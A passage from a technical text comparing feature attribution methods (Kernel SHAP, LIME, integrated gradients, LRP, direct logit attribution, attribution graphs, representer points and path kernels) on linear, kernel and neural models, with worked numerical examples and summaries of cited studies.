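The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter where a method evaluates it. For Kernel SHAP, v(S) is a constant plus one term for each present feature, so the regression fits perfectly. Any sample of coalitions varied enough to determine the coefficients then gives the exact answer. Sampling coalitions causes errors only when the score contains interactions.

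LRP's attributions depend on the propagation rule. In the running example, the rule above gives (3, 0) and leaves −1 for the bias. The variant that keeps only positive terms is a poor choice for a linear model. The first loan applicant's score of 2.2 was the sum of 4 for income, −2 for late payments and 0.2 for the bias. That variant assigns 2.1 to income, 0.1 to the bias and 0 to late payments.

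LIME needs the most care in this comparison. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers the weights of a linear function when it doesn't discretize the features into boxes and the sample is large. The user still has to multiply each weight by xⱼ − rⱼ to get that feature's contribution.

With boxes, Garreau and von Luxburg show that when the score is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's weight, by a factor that differs between features. Rearranging their formula shows that the coefficient of feature j is wⱼ times the difference between the feature's average value inside the input's box and its average value outside. Suppose that a feature has a standard normal distribution and the bandwidth is very wide. The top two quartile boxes meet at 0.67, so a value of 0.6 gets 0.43wⱼ, while 0.7 and 3 both get 1.69wⱼ. The contributions relative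 to the mean would be 0.6wⱼ, 0.7wⱼ and 3wⱼ.

A narrower bandwidth can give an important feature a coefficient of zero. The weights πᵢ move the centre of the sample towards the input, and the coefficient is zero when that centre reaches the middle of the box. For the value 0.6, this happens at a bandwidth of about 0.88, however large wⱼ is. At a bandwidth of 0.5, the coefficient is about −0.25wⱼ, which has the wrong sign because most of the nearby points outside the box lie just above it.

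Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis uses the distance between the points themselves, whereas the standard software uses the distance between their codes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the software's version, in which a point's weight depends only on how many boxes it shares with the input. This removes the problem for a linear score, because the averages inside and outside a box no longer depend on the bandwidth.

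But a very small bandwidth still fails in practice. At 0.1, a point that differs from the input in one box has a weight of e^(−50), so almost all the weight in the fit falls on points with the same code as the input, and even a slight penalty sets every coefficient to zero. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports coefficients of zero at a bandwidth of 0.1 when explaining a random forest trained on wine data. Increasing the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features.

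### Where they part on the Gaussian classifier

In the Gaussian fit of the running example, the score is 0 at the baseline (1, 1) and 0.42 at the input x = (3, 2).

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | −0.80 | −0.42 | −1.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.42 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | −0.14 | 0.42 |

The first row is the gradient at x, (−0.40, −0.42), multiplied by the differences from the baseline, 2 and 1. Both slopes are negative because x lies beyond the peak of the score, and multiplying them by the full differences wrongly assumes that they stay the same all the way back to the baseline.

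Integrated gradients adds up the slope along the whole line from the baseline, (1, 1), to x, (3, 2). For feature 1, the slope is positive over the first 60 percent of the line, which adds about 1.00 to the contribution, and negative afterwards, which subtracts 0.24, leaving 0.76. The other method gives the opposite sign because it describes only a small step from x, where the slope is negative.

*What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) draws a similar distinction using pictures of cars. The gradient shows which changes to a picture would raise or lower the classifier's score for "car", while a decomposition of the score shows what in the picture makes the classifier label it a car.

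The Shapley method changes one feature at a time and averages each feature's effect on the score over the two possible orders. As in the previous section, changing feature 1 alone takes the score to 0.69 and changing feature 2 alone leaves it at 0, so the Shapley values are (0.55, −0.14).

Kernel SHAP gives the same result. It finds the φ₁ and φ₂ that sum to 0.42 and are closest to the single-feature values of 0.69 and 0, so it subtracts 0.14 from each.

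Integrated gradients attributes more than twice as large a reduction to feature 2 because its straight-line path passes near the peak, where the score reaches about 0.88. Feature 2 multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as x₂ moves away from 1, so the same proportional decrease in that factor lowers the score more near the peak than at either end of the path. Both sets of contributions are complete, and nothing about the classifier makes one preferable to the other.

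Without boxes, LIME gives slopes, which for normally distributed samples equal the average gradient over the weighted sample. The slopes are (−0.10, −0.15) if the weighted sample has a standard deviation of 1 around x, and (0.011, −0.003) if it has a standard deviation of 3. The first slope changes sign at a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the bandwidth determines whether feature 1 appears to count for or against the positive class.

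Higgs and colleagues found similar groupings in a neural network they trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, like weather. When they correlated the signed attributions of seven methods, the plain gradient formed one group, gradient times input and LRP a second, and integrated gradients and Shapley values a third. The gradient was almost uncorrelated with the gradient-times-input group (−0.08 to 0.02). Ignoring signs raised these correlations to as much as 0.35.

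Because the equations are known, they also computed reference values for each group without the network, and each reference correlated best with its own group. They conclude that the groups measure different things instead of approximating one true explanation. That fits the Gaussian example, where every row of the table is a correct calculation.

### A disagreement blamed on approximation

The most striking reported disagreement for a kernel classifier comes from the drug-discovery study of Mastropietro and colleagues. They explained a Gaussian support vector machine with SVERAD, their exact method, and with Kernel SHAP. They also trained a random forest on the same compounds and explained it with Kernel SHAP and with TreeSHAP, an exact method for trees. The median correlations were:

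| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine: SVERAD and Kernel SHAP | 0.12 |
| Random forest: TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP | 0.994 |
| Both models with Kernel SHAP | 0.75 |
| SVERAD on one model, TreeSHAP on the other | −0.04 |

Mastropietro and colleagues attribute the 0.12 to the approximation in Kernel SHAP and conclude that support vector machines need exact values. With 5,487 features, sampling coalitions surely causes some error. But the two methods also use different value functions. SVERAD leaves absent features out of the kernel, while Kernel SHAP fills them in from 100 training compounds.

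A case small enough to solve exactly shows how much this can matter. The previous section explained the score of (1, 1, 0) in a classifier trained on that point and (1, 0, 1). SVERAD gives (0.26, 0.76, −0.03), while the marginal values, with the two training points as the background, are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Both are exact, yet their correlation is only 0.15. This three-feature example can't establish what happened with 5,487 features, but it shows that a correlation near 0.12 can occur without sampling error.

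The background sample is a less likely cause. For the random forest, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP agreed almost perfectly even though Kernel SHAP used 100 compounds as background and TreeSHAP used the whole training set.

The output scale could have some effect on the correlation. SVERAD's values are in log-odds, which are a linear function of the score, so converting the score to log-odds can't change a correlation within one compound. If Kernel SHAP explained the probability instead, the flattening of the logistic curve would change the contributions unevenly. But this effect would have to be very large to reduce the correlation to 0.12 by itself.

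A follow-up study provides better evidence. Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, repeated the comparison for ten protein targets, with 2,048 features and four types of model. Kernel SHAP again agreed with TreeSHAP on random forests, with a correlation of 0.97. It also gave similar values, with a correlation of 0.94, for two support vector machines, one with a Gaussian kernel and the other with a Tanimoto kernel, which measures the proportion of substructures that two molecules share. Random sampling error would not produce such agreement between separate models, although a systematic bias in Kernel SHAP might.

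The pattern of disagreement is also consistent with a difference in value functions. For inactive compounds, SVERAD's feature contributions summed to almost zero, while Kernel SHAP's supported the correct prediction. Completeness alone could produce this pattern, because it requires each method's contributions to add up to the difference between the compound's score and a baseline. Kernel SHAP's baseline is the average score over a background of active and inactive compounds, and an inactive compound scores below that average. SVERAD's baseline is the bias, which in the original study was already well on the inactive side.

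Lamens and Bajorath suggest limited convergence and random sampling as causes, and recommend checking explanations with more than one method. Approximation may well matter for neural networks, where Kernel SHAP gave different results from DeepSHAP, another approximation that also fills in features from background data. For the Gaussian support vector machine, the value function seems more likely to be the main cause. Computing exact marginal values with the same background data and model output would settle the question, and the methods for product kernels make this feasible.

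### Similar predictions from different models

Attributions can also differ because the models differ, even when they make the same decision. In the running example, all four kernels assign x = (3, 2) to the positive class. With the baseline (1, 1), the Shapley values are (2, 0) for the linear kernel, (1, 0) for histogram intersection, (3.25, 0.5) for the polynomial kernel and (0.55, −0.14) for the Gaussian. Feature 2 therefore counts for the decision with the polynomial kernel, against it with the Gaussian and not at all with the other two.

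In an early example with text, Arras and colleagues sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with a linear support vector machine and with neural networks. The support vector machine was 80.1 percent accurate and the best network 80.2 percent. They used LRP to attribute the network's scores to words. For the support vector machine, they assigned each word present its wⱼxⱼ plus an equal share of the bias. In one post, words such as "the" and "is" made large contributions to the support vector machine's score, and "sickness" lowered its score for the topic of medicine. The network's score came mainly from words related to the topic.

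"What is relevant in a text document?" (Arras et al., 2017) concluded that the neural network was more explainable than the linear model, based on how well summaries built from each model's word contributions grouped documents by topic. But the linear model's contributions are an exact account of its score, apart from the bias, which is divided equally among the words. If common words have large contributions, the model used them, and anyone auditing the model needs to know that.

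Siemers and Bajorath (2023), in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, found that the two types of model classified compounds almost identically but had different patterns of Shapley values, and concluded that they learn differently. Missing substructures mattered about as much as present ones in the random forests, but contributed little to correct predictions in the support vector machines, which used the Tanimoto kernel.

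However, they explained each type of model with its own exact method. The forest's values divide a probability, while the support vector machine's divide a distance from the hyperplane. Mastropietro and colleagues found that the correlation between a support vector machine's attributions and a forest's was −0.04 with model-specific methods and 0.75 with Kernel SHAP for both. Much of the apparent difference in what the models learned could therefore come from the explanation methods.

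In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only test cases for which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' Shapley values averaged 0.68 when both models were tree-based and 0.42 when one was logistic regression. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, for defendants whom both a boosted tree model and logistic regression rated high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions in the tree model and age in logistic regression.

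The gap is probably real, but the choice of models may not be its only cause, because the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. A second experiment compared models trained on identical splits of the data and found a perfect correlation between boosted tree models with different random seeds. This is a weak control, because the default settings use no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produces the same model.

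Thackshanaramana also proves that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction, and claims that it disappears if the relationship is additive. The second claim can't be right in general. Trees can fit a U-shaped effect of a single feature, which a linear model can't, so their attributions will differ even without an interaction.

Two models can predict the same class for an input and still have different marginal Shapley values. These values depend only on a model's outputs at the input and at the artificial inputs that mix it with the background, and nearly all of those outputs can differ between models that agree on the class.

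### Bright pixels and large contributions

A large attribution may reflect the input's values more than anything the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. We know the networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it because their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

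The researchers then explained test images with five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, even in networks trained on images without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's relative importance, while its role in training, as either informative or equally common in both classes, explained at most 3 percent.

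The formula wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) shows part of the reason. With a black baseline, a bright pixel is far from its baseline value and gets a large contribution for a given weight. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colours coded in reverse, so that dark pixels had high values and a baseline of zero meant white instead of black. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but one version of LRP and a SHAP method for networks now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

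Two methods continued to highlight the watermark, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues suggest that these methods respond to sharp edges. The researchers also ignored the signs of the attributions, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. Still, a highlighted watermark is not enough evidence that a model learned to rely on it. Comparing the model's scores with and without the watermark is a more direct check.

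### Deletion tests

Researchers often compare attribution methods by deleting features. They replace them with a neutral value, starting with the highest-ranked, and record how quickly the model's score falls. A faster fall is supposed to indicate a better ranking. Arras and colleagues deleted words this way and found that LRP identified relevant words better than squared gradients did.

For a linear score, the result of a deletion test is known in advance, because replacing xⱼ with rⱼ lowers the score by wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ) whatever else has already been deleted. Ranking features by this quantity therefore gives the fastest possible fall, and ranking by squared weights can do worse because it ignores the features' values. In the newsgroup experiment, the two rankings for the linear model agreed on the most relevant word in only 51 percent of documents. A deletion test can catch a mistake in the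 calculation, but it can't show that the baseline was a sensible choice or that a feature is related to the label. Wilming and colleagues point out that deletion itself assigns importance to suppressors.

On the Gaussian classifier, replacing feature 1 with its baseline value of 1 lowers the score of x from 0.42 to 0, and replacing feature 2 raises it to 0.69. The test therefore rejects gradient times difference, which has the wrong sign for feature 1. It can't separate integrated gradients from Shapley values, because both rank the features in the same order. If deletion means setting a feature to 0 instead, removing feature 2 doesn't change the score.

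Deleting features from a nonlinear model creates inputs unlike the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids this, but it measures something different, because the new model can use correlated features as substitutes.

Lamens and Bajorath ran the retraining version, removing the lowest-ranked features first. Accuracy stayed high until about 2,000 of the 2,048 features were gone. The results were similar for Kernel SHAP and the model-specific methods, although most of their values were barely correlated. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that individual contributions are right.

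### An impossibility theorem and its exception

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a common inference, from a positive contribution to the claim that raising the feature would raise the score, can be no better than guessing. They consider someone who sees only the attribution and must decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example that the score rises with feature j or that it falls. They judge any decision rule by its worst case over all the models that fit each description.

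The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here requires that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies partly outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the model class is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

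One feature is enough to illustrate the proof. With x₂ fixed at 1, moving x₁ from a baseline of 1 to 3 changes the Gaussian classifier's score from 0 to 0.69, so completeness gives feature 1 a contribution of 0.69. The straight line 0.344(x₁ − 1) also goes from 0 to 0.69, so it gives the feature the same contribution. But at x₁ = 3, the Gaussian score is falling while the line is rising. A rich class contains models that behave in any chosen way near the input and vary between there and the baseline so as to produce any chosen attribution.

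A linear model has the same slope everywhere. If we know that the score is linear and that xⱼ differs from rⱼ, we can divide the feature's contribution by xⱼ − rⱼ to get wⱼ, which determines the effect of any change in the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues note this exception, saying that most attribution methods identify linear models correctly.

The exception doesn't extend to every additive model. In the histogram intersection fit, feature 1 contributes 1 to the score of x relative to the baseline (1, 1), but raising it further has no effect because the curve is flat beyond 2. Predicting the effect of changing a feature therefore requires its curve, not just a single contribution. A Gaussian kernel model with enough training examples can approximate any continuous function over a limited range, so the problem applies to it in practice.

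*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions, and proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead. For example, with a zero baseline, each feature in the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) has a Shapley value of ½, but deleting either one removes the entire score. Giving the pair a single contribution of 1 avoids suggesting that half the score would remain after deleting one feature.

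To find out what would happen if a feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of that feature. This takes very little work with a kernel classifier. In the Gaussian fit, raising x₁ from 3 to 4 lowers the score of x from 0.42 to 0.09, even though feature 1 contributes positively under both integrated gradients and Shapley values.

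## Linear and kernel attributions inside neural networks

Neural networks are nonlinear, but most neural classifiers end by computing a linear score. The earlier layers turn the input x into the activations of the last hidden layer, h(x), and the score is f(x) = w·h(x) + b₀. The formulas for linear scores therefore apply, with activations in place of features.

Take a small network with two hidden units,

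h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and a last layer with weights (0.8, −0.8) and no bias. The training points a = (2, 1) and b = (0, 1) have activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores are 0.8 and −0.8. The input x = (3, 2) has activations of (3, 0) and a score of 2.4, all of it from the first unit. This attribution is exact, but the first unit combines both input features, so we still don't know how much each feature contributed.

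We can go back one layer by holding fixed which units are active. Near x, only the first unit is active, so the network computes 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1.6. With a zero baseline, x₁ contributes 2.4 and x₂ contributes 1.6. But at the baseline (0, 0), this formula equals −1.6, while the network's actual output is 0. Researchers make much larger networks linear in the same way, by freezing the nonlinear parts at the values they take for one input. The resulting linear model can be wrong for any input that would change those values.

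### Direct logit attribution

Most language models are transformers. At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an embedding of the current token (a word or part of a word). Each layer adds to this vector the outputs of several attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A final linear layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds of one against the other.

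The final stream is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Call these vectors c₁, …, c_m. Before the last layer, many models divide the stream by its root mean square, ρ. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the resulting decomposition for tokens y and y′:

logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·c₁ + … + w·c_m)/ρ,

where w is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors, after a fixed rescaling. Direct logit attribution credits component i with w·cᵢ/ρ. This is the usual linear formula with a zero baseline, except that it divides the score among components instead of coordinates.

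The difficulty is that ρ depends on every component. Suppose that the stream has only two coordinates, that w = (1, 0), and that three components write to the stream in the order below. The final stream is (7, 1), its root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, and the logit difference is 7/5 = 1.4.

| Component | Output | Direct attribution | Fall if removed | Change when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
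| Embedding | (1, 7) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Attention head | (6, 0) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| MLP | (0, −6) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The MLP gets no direct credit because it writes nothing in the direction of w. But it cancels most of the second coordinate, which lowers ρ from 7 to 5 and raises the logit difference from 1 to 1.4. The head gets most of the credit, yet removing it leaves a stream of (1, 1), which still has a logit difference of 1.

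Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. For each attention head, they compared the direct attribution with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average discrepancy was 49 percent of the average effect. They then replaced the changing denominator in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model to recover. This reduced the discrepancy to zero and slightly increased the model's loss, so the attributions are exact for the new model, which resembles the original but is not identical to it.

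The last column of the table follows a suggestion in *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), which studies a video classifier with a similar normalisation step. The method averages the gradient of the normalised score along the path the stream takes as each block adds its output, so each block's total credit is the change in the score when it writes. A component that only makes the stream longer gets no credit. In the video classifier, the part of the readout direction that responds only to the stream's length was 32 to 44 percent of the whole, so the correction is substantial. The contributions add up to the score, but they depend on the order in which the blocks write.

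All three columns also leave out a component's effect on later layers. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later attention heads can amplify or cancel what a head writes, and can reverse the sign of its effect. A later MLP may also turn an output that seems irrelevant into the answer, which no linear readout of the earlier output can detect. Direct attribution therefore tends to favour the last components to write. It can also be spread across many components. In a Qwen model, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that 14 heads accounted for half of the direct swing in the answer's logit, and 46 accounted for 80 percent.

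### Attribution graphs

Tracing effects through the MLPs requires a linear substitute for them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) trains a cross-layer transcoder to imitate a model's MLPs. The transcoder's units are called features, but they are learned and are not the model's inputs. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if the sum exceeds a threshold, and adds a vector to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what they respond to.

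For a single prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
2. Add an error term at each layer to make up the difference from the real output.
3. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws from the others) and the normalisation denominators at their values in the original model.
4. For each pair of active features s and t, with s earlier, multiply the activation of s by the total weight of the linear paths from s to t.

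After step 3, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. The input to feature t's threshold is therefore a sum of terms a_s·w_st, one for each earlier feature, token embedding or error term s. Each term has the same form as wⱼxⱼ in a linear classifier. Drawing each term as an edge gives an attribution graph.

For the prompt "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed only in its last digit, from 95 to 98.

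*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph is first of all an explanation of the substitute, so it matters how well the transcoder matches the model. With the error terms the match is perfect, but only on the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Without error terms or freezing, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

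A more demanding test compared the effects of changing features in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing the first feature. Attribution graphs therefore seem good at suggesting which features matter, but less reliable for estimating the size of effects across many layers.

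Evidence from 2026 varies with the model and the test:

- *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open implementation for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, reports a replacement score of about 0.8. This is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error terms.
- *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement on the next token for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It used 50 prompts per stage of a specific task, so this is hard to compare with the 50 percent above. Agreement is also informative only without error terms, which force a match.
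- *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its original performance when transcoders replaced late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should verify the match for each model and task, because most tests have used small models and short texts similar to the training data.

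Freezing attention also removes part of the explanation. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, extends the method to decompose attention.

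### Representer points

The last layer can also be divided among training examples. Yeh and others proposed this in 2018 under the name representer point selection, and Song, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection*, restate the derivation. Write hᵢ for the last hidden activations of training example i, leave out the bias, and suppose that training minimises

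(1/n) Σ ℓ(w·hᵢ, yᵢ) + λ‖w‖².

As for any linear model with a smooth loss, setting the gradient to zero gives the coefficients:

w = Σ αᵢhᵢ, with αᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/(2λn),

where ℓ′ᵢ is again the slope of the loss. The score of any input x is then Σ αᵢ hᵢ·h(x), which is a dual form with the kernel hᵢ·h(x). Unlike the representer theorem, this argument doesn't need a global minimum. It needs only a zero gradient in the last layer, however the earlier layers came about.

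The small network satisfies this condition for squared error with λ = 0.125. Both training scores miss their targets by 0.2, so the slopes are −0.4 for a and 0.4 for b, and the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.8. In the hidden layer, the input x = (3, 2) has an inner product of 3 with a and 0 with b, so a contributes the whole score of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

In practice, people often train networks without this penalty or stop before the gradient reaches zero. The usual remedy is to fit a new, penalised last layer to the network's own outputs and explain that layer instead. The shares are then exact only for the substitute layer. They also leave out an example's effect on the earlier layers, where the network may have learned most from it.

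### Importance times similarity

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, asked which ways of crediting training examples satisfy certain axioms. For example, a training example with no effect on its own prediction should have no effect on any other. Another axiom concerns cycles: the effects of a on b, b on c and c on a should have the same product as the effects in the opposite direction. Together with three more technical conditions, these hold exactly when the effect of example i on input x has the form

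αᵢK(xᵢ, x),

where K is a kernel and αᵢ is an overall importance that doesn't depend on x. Tsai and colleagues call explanations of this form generalized representers.

The theorem allows many different measures of an example's effect. For ridge regression, an example's share, its removal effect and its influence function all have this form, although they can differ in size and even in sign. Requiring the effects to add up to the score would narrow the choice, but they can do so only if the score is a weighted sum of kernel similarities to the training examples.

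One natural kernel takes all the layers into account. If θ contains all the network's parameters, the tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to θ. A small training step of size η on example i changes θ by −ηℓ′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), which changes the score of x by about −ηℓ′ᵢK(xᵢ, x). So two inputs are similar if training on one moves the score of the other.

Tsai and colleagues compared several importances and kernels on two image and two text data sets. They trained small convolutional networks to separate two classes of about 6,000 examples each. For a given test input, they removed up to 10 percent of the training examples, starting with those that a method rated as lowering the input's score the most, and retrained. A larger average rise in the score means that the method found harmful examples more successfully:

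| Importance | Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from a kernel model fitted to the network | Tangent, end of training | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| Loss slope at the end of training | Tangent, end of training | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Loss slopes summed over training | Tangent, end of training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Loss slopes summed over training | Tangent, start of training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
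| Loss slopes summed over training | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Random removal | – | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Summing the slopes over training worked best, probably because an example that the network now fits well has a small final slope even if it mattered a lot earlier in training. The first row comes closest to dividing the score exactly, but of the three importances it predicted the effects of removal worst. Using all the layers clearly beat using only the last one, except on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The influence function's kernel did slightly better still on images (3.66 and 3.46) but much worse on text (0.42 and 0.92).

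### Path kernels

Jacot and others showed in 2018 that the tangent kernel hardly changes during training if a network is wide enough and suitably scaled, so such a network behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. The kernels of the networks in the table did change. The kernel from the end of training did better than the kernel from the start, most of all on CIFAR-10 and the toxic comments, because the networks were learning new features. Recursive feature machines imitate this process.

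Pedro Domingos argued in 2020, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, that a similar result holds even when the kernel changes. If training takes very small steps on the total loss, adding up the effects of all the steps gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓ′ᵢ(t) K_t(xᵢ, x) dt,

where f₀ is the untrained network and K_t the tangent kernel at time t. Domingos defines the path kernel as the integral of K_t over training. Dividing and multiplying by it turns each term into a coefficient times a similarity, as in the dual form. The coefficient is the example's average slope over training, with the sign reversed, and each moment counts in proportion to K_t(xᵢ, x).

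The objection is that these weights, and so the coefficients, depend on x. For example, suppose the model f(x) = px₁ + q²x₂ is trained on the single example (1, 1), starting with a small positive q and a score below the target. The tangent kernel between the training example and (1, 0) is always 1, so the coefficient for (1, 0) is a plain average over training. The kernel between the training example and (0, 1) is 4q², which grows during training. The average for (0, 1) therefore gives more weight to later stages, when the error is smaller, so the training example gets a smaller coefficient for (0, 1) than for (1, 0).

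Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients depend on x, but this dependence weakens the claim considerably, because almost any function can be written as a kernel machine if the coefficients can vary with x. The integral still describes how each example moved the score during training. TracIn, a popular method for finding influential examples, approximates it using a few saved versions of the network.

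Later work removes the coefficients' dependence on x in two ways. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell and others, 2023) gives an exact formula for ordinary gradient descent with steps of finite size. The parameters move in a straight line during each step, so the exact change in the score can be computed from the average gradient of f(x) along that line. Each training example has a separate coefficient for every step. *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels* (Yilan Chen and others, 2023) uses gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the score. Every training example then has the same fixed coefficient, but the sum gives the change in the loss on a labelled test input, not the change in its score.

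In both versions, the similarity between two inputs depends on the whole training run, and therefore on all the other training examples. Removing one example would delete its term and also change the similarities, so even an exact formula doesn't predict the effect of removal.

### Learned inputs

A bank's classifier has inputs such as income and late payments, which an applicant can understand and dispute. The inputs to the linear part of a network are activations or transcoder features, and someone has to work out what they represent. Correlated features also remain a problem, because a learned feature can be a suppressor variable.

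The list of learned features is also not unique. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders, which are a related method for finding features, often share fewer than half of their features when trained with different random seeds. Ameisen and colleagues tested 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", looking for a feature that makes it say that word. No feature was active on all 12, so what a person would call one concept was spread over several features. Ameisen and colleagues often group similar features by hand, which makes the graphs easier to read but adds another choice that the model doesn't determine.

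Feature labels can be wrong even in simple cases. When Ameisen and colleagues checked each feature on all 10,000 two-digit addition problems, they found mistakes in labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. One feature they had labeled as representing sums ending in 5 actually detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

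## Choosing and reporting an explanation of a decision

An exact attribution accounts for a score, but the person affected usually cares about the decision, which depends only on which side of the threshold the score falls. Take a linear classifier with three yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2.5.

If all three features are 1, the score is 3.5 and the class is positive. Relative to a baseline of zero, x₁, x₂ and x₃ contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the score, so x₂ contributes twice as much as x₃. But x₂ and x₃ have the same effect on the class, because the score is positive exactly when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The Shapley values for the decision itself (1 for positive, 0 for negative) are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

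Even these don't tell the person which features were enough to settle the decision, or what would have to change to reverse it.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Many people think a linear classifier explains itself, because anyone can read its weights. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
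- Decomposability: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: we understand how training behaves, for instance that it converges to a unique solution.

Linear models generally have algorithmic transparency. They lose simulatability when they have too many features, and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Listing 5,000 exact contributions doesn't make such a model much more transparent. Gaussian kernel classifiers are even harder to simulate, because each prediction requires comparing the input with every training example that has a nonzero coefficient.

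Decomposability is also fragile because weights depend on which features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A feature's contribution also depends on its value and the baseline, so *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) overstates the case for linear models when it counts them as decomposable because the size and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution".

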